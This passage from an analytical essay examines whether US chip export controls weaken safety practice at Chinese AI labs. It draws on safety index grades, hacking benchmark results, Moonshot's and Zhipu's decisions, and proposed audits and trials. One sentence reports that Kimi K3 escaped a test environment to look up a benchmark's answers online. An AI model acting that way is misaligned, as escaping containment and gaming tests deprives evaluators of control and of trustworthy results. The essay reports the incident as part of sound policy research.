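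Competition can also weaken safety commitments at labs with plenty of chips. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Competition might therefore lead Chinese labs to weaken their safety practices even if they had as many chips as Google.

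### A lab short of chips without export controls

Mistral came last, behind all three Chinese labs. It had not published a safety framework, and reviewers wrote that its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI. American chip controls can't be the reason for its low rank, so a lab can have weak safety practice without them.

But Mistral is short of compute too. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, or roughly 9,500 H100-equivalents if each chip counts as about two and a half H100s. MiniMax could have rented about that many with its 2025 research budget, and Zhipu could have rented more. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mistral's vice president of science calling its cluster "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

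Mistral's low score is therefore consistent with scarce compute harming safety practice, but it casts doubt on the claim that the controls are the main source of the problem. A start-up may be short of chips simply because it can't afford more, and without the controls Zhipu might have been in Mistral's position.

Mistral's more recent behaviour complicates this. The Institute's evidence concerned an older model, Mistral Large 3. In August the company released a small model that checks whether other models' output breaks a policy, as SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) describes. In October it let security companies and state authorities look for dangers in Large 4 for about three weeks before it published the weights. Mistral reports that the finished model refuses 97 per cent of malicious hacking requests, more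 than any other open model it tested:

| Model | Malicious hacking requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

Mistral ran this comparison to promote its own model, and refusals matter less in an open model than in a closed one because users can remove them. Still, the three Chinese models scored from 51 to 94 per cent under the same export controls. Moonshot, which depends heavily on foreign data centres, did almost as well as Mistral.

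Mistral and Moonshot both did safety work on hacking in October, just as their models became good enough at it to attract customers and worry governments. That suggests a model's abilities can prompt testing at a lab with few chips. But Mistral calls Large 4 its largest model, so its compute probably also grew between its two models.

### Which labs would the Chinese ones have resembled?

The size of the Chinese labs' deficit depends on which labs they are compared with. The three Chinese labs average 0.74, about one point below the five American labs (1.78) but almost the same as Meta, xAI and Mistral (0.77).

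Neither comparison measures the effect of the controls, because that depends on which labs the Chinese ones would have resembled without them. If Alibaba would by now be competing with Google for the best model, Google is the fair comparison, and the controls may have reduced Alibaba's safety work as well as its capability. Leading labs have stronger models to test and more officials watching them, so falling behind could itself reduce testing. If DeepSeek would still have been a talented start-up a few months behind the leaders, Mistral is a better comparison. Comparing Chinese labs only with labs that trail the leaders assumes, before looking at any evidence, that no Chinese lab would have been a leader without the controls.

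With so few labs, the Chinese average could also be low by chance. Of the 84 ways to pick three of the nine companies, 10 (about one in eight) give an average as low as the Chinese one or lower.

### Where the Chinese labs fall furthest behind

A chip shortage should do most damage in Risk Assessment, which includes dangerous-capability evaluations. It should do little in Governance and Accountability, which covers whistleblower policies and whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Turning the letters back into points gives these average gaps between the three leaders and the three Chinese labs:

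| Domain | Gap in points | Does the work need much compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.3 | Some of it |
| Governance | 2.0 | No |
| Information sharing | 2.0 | No |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | No |
| Existential safety | 1.2 | Alignment research can |
| Current harms | 0.9 | Some of it |

The Chinese labs are almost as far behind on governance and information sharing as on testing. The small differences among the top four gaps may come from rounding, because the Institute seems to round scores down to the nearest letter. For example, Zhipu's six letter grades average 0.57 points, but its published score is 0.88. An F can therefore mean any score from zero to just below a D-.

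Much of Risk Assessment is cheap too. Three of its six indicators concern whether outsiders review the company's tests, try the model before release or earn rewards for finding flaws. A fourth covers human trials, which no company ran on the flagship model the Institute examined. OpenAI's reported biology tests for GPT-5.5 include three sets of written questions, about 600 in all. Answering them at 10,000 tokens each would take about 6 million tokens, which would cost less than $20 at Moonshot's prices for Kimi K2.5. The expensive part was the expertise, since specialists wrote the questions and OpenAI compared the model with people who had doctorates. The Institute found no biological or hacking evaluations for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3.

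Compute should matter most in the Existential Safety domain, because it includes alignment research. But all six labs outside the leading three got an F there, so the grades can't show whether the Chinese labs do less of this research than Meta. The domain also covers strategy, which needs no chips. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Zhipu had said it was developing a plan for existential risk. Half a year later, reviewers still used the phrase "complete passivity" for deferring entirely to government guidance, as Zhipu does.

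Chinese labs do best on Current Harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba scored above Meta, xAI and Mistral. Much of this grade depends on benchmarks run by other organisations, so it relies less on what a lab publishes. Chinese labs' lower scores in other areas may therefore partly reflect weak disclosure. Chinese content rules probably also help on Current Harms, because a model that has passed official tests for illegal output should do well on similar questions abroad. Reviewers also marked American companies down for lawsuits and scandals over self-harm and child safety. Similar harm in China might be less likely to reach an American court or newspaper, which would make Chinese labs look better than they should.

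### Do Western expectations explain the low grades?

Many of the indicators concern things that American companies do voluntarily. Five of the ten in Information Sharing are about whether a company has joined an outside initiative, including a reporting scheme run by the G7, of which China isn't a member. The Institute writes that it is difficult to compare the two countries fairly, because American companies tend to make voluntary commitments while Chinese companies follow draft laws and government standards. It gave the reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing, and the other six work in North America or Britain.

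The Institute's treatment of hacking tests shows how this could lower a grade. Zhipu's report on GLM-5 gives a score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, which the Institute noted was "not related to risk assessment". Anthropic used the same benchmark in a safety evaluation, and the Institute listed it as evidence. The distinction is reasonable, because Anthropic said what the results meant for its decision to release the model, while Zhipu apparently presented its score as an achievement. But it means the grade depends on how a company explains a test as well as on whether it ran one.

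Western expectations don't explain why Mistral did worse than every Chinese lab, or why xAI did worse than two of them. Reviewers also seem to have given the three Chinese companies some credit for their country's laws, since they wrote that the companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment.

The survey is a smaller problem. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu returned the 35-question form, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. The four highest scores all went to companies that answered. Answering may raise a grade, because it gives reviewers more to credit and is itself an indicator, or companies with good practice may be more willing to describe it. Zhipu answered and Alibaba didn't, but they scored almost the same, so answering probably doesn't change a grade much.

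The Institute relies mostly on public information that it can't verify, so a Chinese lab that ran good tests without disclosing them would still score badly.

### Different laws, and one lab for each case

The companies also work under different laws. All five American companies have published safety frameworks, and the other four have not. The first frameworks were voluntary and appeared more than two years before California's law on frameworks took effect, so the law might not explain this difference.

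The effect of European law is harder to assess. The Institute contrasts Europe's strict AI rules with Mistral's last place, but its evidence ends two months before regulators could enforce those rules on general-purpose models. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, explains that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrections. Mistral did its safety work on Large 4 after that date, so enforcement may have encouraged it, though its customers in cybersecurity may have too.

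Publishing the weights may not exempt Mistral either. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Act's open-source exemption does not cover frontier models. Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it would exceed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations if Mistral trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens.

The Index also has too few companies to hold these differences constant. Mistral is the only European lab, the only non-Chinese lab short of compute, and the only one whose leaders the reviewers described as consistently dismissive of the dangers. Any of these could explain its score. If a second European start-up with equally few chips had scored 2, Mistral would not be good evidence that scarce compute harms safety practice.

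### Other labs worth comparing

Several companies outside the Index could fill these gaps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Magic, an American start-up. All four have far less compute than the leading labs, so a shortage of chips doesn't stop a company from writing a framework.

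The frameworks' contents are more informative. METR found that only seven of the twelve commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it, which takes more runs and more engineering than a quick test. The five that leave this out are from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia. The first three are what we would expect if labs with less compute avoided promising tests that need a lot of it, but a shortage of compute probably doesn't explain the omission by xAI or by Nvidia, which makes the chips.

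G42 is an especially interesting comparison because it has published a safety framework even though the United States has also required licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates. It may have published the framework partly to reassure American officials. Chinese labs lack that motive, since no safety policy of theirs would be likely to get the chips released. Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, could be compared with Baidu, which is in the same business but faces the controls.

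The Institute could also grade more Chinese labs. The three it grades do not include ByteDance, which probably has the most compute of any Chinese developer, or Moonshot, which has published hacking tests and is losing its chips abroad. Adding both would let the same reviewers compare a Chinese lab that has plenty of chips with one that is running short.

Chinese labs can also be compared with today's leading labs when they were small. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, and that spending has lately been growing fourfold a year. If it grew that fast earlier too, Anthropic spent about $260 million in 2023, the year it published the first prominent safety framework. Zhipu spent about 70 per cent as much in the first half of 2025 alone. The comparison is imperfect because a dollar bought less computing in 2023 and Anthropic's founders had set the company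 up to work on safety. To study the founders' influence, researchers could look for other labs with about Zhipu's budget but different founders, and record what each lab tested.

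## Evidence from inside the labs and from experiments

Adding more labs to these comparisons would help but might never settle the question, because the possible causes tend to occur together. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first chip controls, the November 2026 rule took effect two days after Nvidia halted its sales, and the Chinese companies with the most chips are also the biggest. Outsiders also can't see why a test is missing. Two labs may both release a model without a biological-weapons test, one because a manager gave the chips to paying customers and the other because nobody thought to run the test.

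People inside the labs know which of these happened, but even they may not know what the lab would have done with more chips. A manager who says "we had no chips for it" is describing the lab's priorities as well as a shortage, and might have used extra chips to train a bigger model.

### Weighing what interested people say

Chinese labs that want more chips benefit if Washington believes its controls make AI less safe, while American supporters of the controls benefit if people believe the opposite. A statement from either side is therefore stronger evidence the less likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false.

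Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, as an example with invented percentages shows. A listener might think there is a one-in-three chance that the controls are the main cause of weak safety practice, and then hear an executive at a lab short of chips blame them. If 90 per cent of such executives would say this if it were true and 60 per cent if it were false, the statement is 1.5 times as likely when the controls are to blame, and the listener's estimate should rise from 33 to 43 per cent. An executive's admission that the lab had spare chips and chose not to run the tests should have a larger effect. If 2 per cent would admit this when the controls are the main cause and 10 per cent when they aren't, the estimate should fall from 33 to 9 per cent.

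By this standard, the remarks Graylin heard in Shanghai are weak evidence, since the speakers were anonymous, gave no figures and were talking to a fellow of an American organisation. Yao Shunyu's comments at the Beijing summit are stronger evidence, because he stressed China's lack of risk-takers even though his employer, Tencent, would gain from blaming chips.

Executives speaking to a Chinese audience aren't trying to persuade Washington, but they may have other motives. Beijing decides which Nvidia chips may enter the country, so an executive who complains of scarcity at home may be lobbying Chinese officials. Both of Liang Wenfeng's explanations for DeepSeek's difficulties could have helped the company. Blaming the chip bans strengthened the case for more chips, and saying that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train the largest models supports its effort to raise at least $12 billion.

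American statements deserve the same skepticism. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips. The accusation strengthens the case for stricter enforcement. If it is true, Moonshot has been less short of chips than it seemed. The following month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with hacking skills close to the best, three days after Zhipu announced one, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. He may be right about the danger, but OpenAI sells a closed model that competes with Zhipu's.

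Figures help if someone can check them. Zhipu's interim results are a formal disclosure to investors, so a false number could get the company into legal trouble. If the next results included a line for safety testing, it would be stronger evidence than interviews.

### Why Moonshot trimmed a model's hacking skills

Moonshot AI has explained one safety decision in enough detail for outsiders to see why it made the decision and much of what it gave up. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more compute spent on post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model on tasks and reward good results. As Moonshot scaled up this stage, it found the model getting steadily better at hacking.

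Maier explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the data for an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

It then measured the effect with its own benchmark. For each task, the model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The programs included the Linux kernel.

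| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

Moonshot's stated reason was that it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reports. It added that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help organisations secure older software. If its aim was to stay behind the closed models, Moonshot needed only a modest cut.

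Outside pressure may have contributed to Moonshot's decision to remove the data. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and Britain's AISI had found that K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. In August, according to Constantin, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. China also proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware, a week before the K3.1 Pro launch. That proposal probably came too late to explain the decision, because Moonshot had to remove the data before it finished training, though the company may have known about the proposal in advance.

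None of the reasons Moonshot gave concerns chips, and it published no compute figures for the model. But the decision did use compute, because Moonshot compared two versions of the model. If it ran all of post-training twice, the comparison used as much extra compute as that entire stage. If the two versions shared most of their training and split near the end, it used far less. Moonshot could have saved this compute by removing the data without a comparison, but it ran the comparison anyway, three months after turning away subscribers.

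Moonshot also accepted a commercial cost. By its own measure, its new model is worse than DeepSeek's at exploiting software flaws, a skill some security companies would pay for. Outsiders can test the released model because its weights are now on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). But they can't check the 90.5 per cent figure without the version that Moonshot trained on the hacking material.

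This case counts against the idea that scarce chips prevent safety work, but it comes from a biased sample. Labs announce the safety work they have done and have no reason to announce tests they cancelled because they ran out of chips.

### Zhipu's note on GLM-5.3

Zhipu reported a similar surprise two months earlier, writing in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. On the ExploitGym benchmark, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within a six-hour limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2, which uses the same base model.

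The note reads like an admission, but it appears among the model's selling points, next to a claim that GLM-5.3 is the best at finding vulnerabilities on CyberGym. The card calls the ability "emergent", but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks. Zhipu could still have been surprised by how quickly the skill improved, but "emergent" makes the result sound less intentional than it was.

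Zhipu then held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model with vetted security partners and strengthened its safeguards. As with Kimi, outside testers had already found weaknesses in the previous model, GLM-5.2. CAISI had reported that it would help develop exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models.

The model card gives enough detail to estimate the most that the hacking tests could have cost:

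- ExploitGym's 869 tasks, at six hours each, come to about 5,200 agent-hours.
- CyberGym's 1,507 tasks had no time limit. At six hours each they would add about 9,000.
- If each agent had sixteen H100s to itself, which is enough to hold the model, and each chip cost $3 an hour, the total would be about $680,000.

Zhipu spent about $1 million a day on R&D compute in the first half of 2025. The tests probably cost much less than $680,000, because many agents can share one set of chips.

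Zhipu also ran Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max on ExploitGym to compare their scores with its own model's. A company that has the resources to test its rivals' hacking skills could also measure how often its own model refuses to hack. The model card includes no such result, although Zhipu may have one that it hasn't published.

Delaying the release of the weights by two weeks used little compute, but it may have made Zhipu's chip shortage slightly worse. Other companies couldn't host the model until the weights came out, so Zhipu had to serve any early customers itself. Zhipu still delayed, probably because the model had become good enough at hacking to worry people.

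### What a lab's own records would reveal

A large group of AI chips normally runs software that decides which jobs go first and keeps a log. The log can show who submitted each job, how many chips it needed, how long it waited, and whether it finished or someone cancelled it. With a year of these logs, an investigator could look for signs of each explanation:

- If chips are the obstacle, staff submit safety tests that then wait for days behind training runs, or managers cancel them when customers need the chips. Waits get shorter after a delivery of chips.
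- If engineers are the obstacle, the tests start promptly but keep failing because of software errors, or nobody reads the results.
- If the lab is in a hurry, managers cancel the remaining tests on the day of release.
- If nobody wants the tests, staff submit few of them even in weeks when chips sit idle.

In an invented example, two labs each plan 100 tests and complete 40. At the first lab, staff submit all 100, and managers cancel 60 after an average wait of nine days. At the second, staff submit only 40, and each starts within an hour. The two labs' safety reports would look the same, but more chips would probably help only the first lab.

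The second lab's short queue could still be misleading. Staff who expect managers to refuse a request stop making it, so a long-standing chip shortage can look like a lack of interest. An investigator would also need the lab's planning documents and budget requests, and would have to ask the people who wrote the list of tests why they submitted so few of them.

The investigator would also have to decide which jobs count as safety tests, since one lab may run a hacking benchmark to advertise a model and another may run it to decide whether to release one. One reasonable rule is to count a test only if someone at the lab had agreed beforehand that a bad result could delay or change the release.

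Labs have good reasons to keep their logs private, since the logs would reveal how they train their models and, at a lab using smuggled chips, could be evidence of a crime. A lab could instead give an auditor the waiting times, cancellations and share of chip-hours for each type of job, without disclosing which chips it has or where they are. Cancelled tests would be the most useful part of this record, but also the easiest to omit.

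### A trial with chips reserved for safety tests

Logs can show that safety tests lost out to other work, but they can't show what would have happened with more chips. A randomised trial could come closer:

1. The labs and a neutral organisation agree on a list of tests. The labs report every test they run to this organisation, which keeps the results confidential, so the trial measures practice instead of disclosure.
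2. Before each flagship release, a coin toss decides whether the lab receives computing credits for it.
3. The credits work only on servers that run approved testing software, so the lab can't use them to train models.
4. Researchers compare all the testing done on releases with and without credits, including tests on the labs' own chips.

| Explanation | What labs do with the credits | What would increase testing |
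|---|---|---|
| Too little compute for testing | Run more tests, especially long agent tasks | Credits alone |
| Busy engineers or too few specialists | Leave many unused | Borrowed engineers or biologists |
| Pressure of being behind | Run only tests that finish before the launch date | An agreement among rivals to wait |
| Distrust of American advice | Refuse them from an American sponsor | The same credits from Singapore |
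| Open-weight business model | Test open models no more than before | Keeping the model on the lab's own servers |
| Weak legal duties | Leave most unused | A legal requirement |
| Culture | Use them only where leaders already care about safety | New leaders |

Labs might leave credits unused for several reasons, so this trial would mainly distinguish a compute shortage from other causes. Lending engineers instead of chips to some labs would show whether those labs lacked staff.

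A lab could also use the credits to free its own compute for training. If it already uses 3 units for testing and receives 2 units of credits, it can run some of its usual tests on the credits and move 2 of its own units to training, leaving total testing at 3. With 6 units of credits, it can free at most its own 3, and testing doubles if it uses all the credits. The credits therefore need to exceed the compute the lab already uses for testing. Any compute they free would help the lab build stronger models, which the controls are meant to prevent.

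The small number of labs is a more serious problem. If nine labs each released four flagship models a year, the trial would have 36 releases a year. If 20 per cent of releases without credits went through the full set of long tests and credits raised this to 60 per cent, researchers would need about 40 releases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If credits raised it only to 40 per cent, they would need nearly 160, or more than four years of releases. Labs that built tests with credits would also reuse them on later models that had no credits, which would make the credits look less effective. Assigning credits to whole labs would avoid this but would leave only nine labs to compare.

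American law limits who can supply the chips, but the November rule still leaves Chinese labs enough offshore compute for a set of long agent tests, so a trial could probably comply with the rule. An outside tester could avoid supplying chips by running the models on its own servers, if the labs were willing to hand over weights before release.

American officials might still see the trial as a loophole. An article in Lawfare argues that Washington has an opportunity to help shape Chinese safety rules for very capable open models. It predicts that Beijing will eventually regulate models' hacking ability, because some attacks would embarrass the Communist Party. A new rule during the trial would affect releases with and without credits, so the comparison would remain fair. But if the rule led every lab to run the full set of tests, the credits could no longer increase testing.

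The trial would also answer a narrower question than whether the controls weaken safety practice. If the United States loosened its controls, labs could use the additional chips for anything and would probably devote only some of them to testing. The effect of chips reserved for testing is therefore roughly the most that the same number of ordinary chips could achieve by easing the shortage. If labs don't test more even with reserved chips, loosening the controls is unlikely to help in this way. If they test much more, that is a good argument for giving them reserved compute, but a weaker one for lifting the controls.

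### Outside tests that cost labs little

An offer of free or cheap outside testing is a rough substitute for the trial. If a lab declines, a lack of resources is probably not its main obstacle to testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that invited companies to register for tests in 2026, does much of the work itself, so companies need to contribute little computing power or staff time. They might still decline because they fear a bad score or don't want to share an unreleased model.

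ChinAI reports that CAICT tested 15 models from Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek in July 2025 and rated two of them high risk. According to Concordia AI, most of the coding models CAICT examined lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking.

These figures don't show how many companies volunteered. Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek all publish weights, so CAICT could have tested their models without asking. The other six developers had no models in the group, perhaps because they declined or because CAICT didn't choose them. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that thirteen Chinese companies signed an industry alliance's commitments on agent safety in February 2026. Signing is much easier than submitting a model for testing, so it is weak evidence that these companies would accept the tests.

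In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. A lab could accept every test on offer and still not be tested for loss of control. In the first results of 2026, which covered agents that run on users' devices, the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe tasks. This is consistent with labs working hardest on what content rules already require, though refusing a harmful task may simply be harder than refusing to write a harmful sentence.

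Concordia AI publishes the results of its own tests, so labs can learn from them without running the tests themselves and only have to fix the problems Concordia found. It launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July 2026, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. Researchers could check whether each lab's next model still has the same weaknesses. The resources needed for testing can't explain why protection against loss of control lagged behind safeguards against misuse in early 2026. The resources needed to fix the problems might, because making a model reliably controllable takes alignment research, which can use a great deal of compute.

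CAICT could make its tests much more informative by publishing which companies it invited and which tests each one declined. If a lab accepted a free hacking test but declined a free biology test, a shortage of chips would not explain the refusal.
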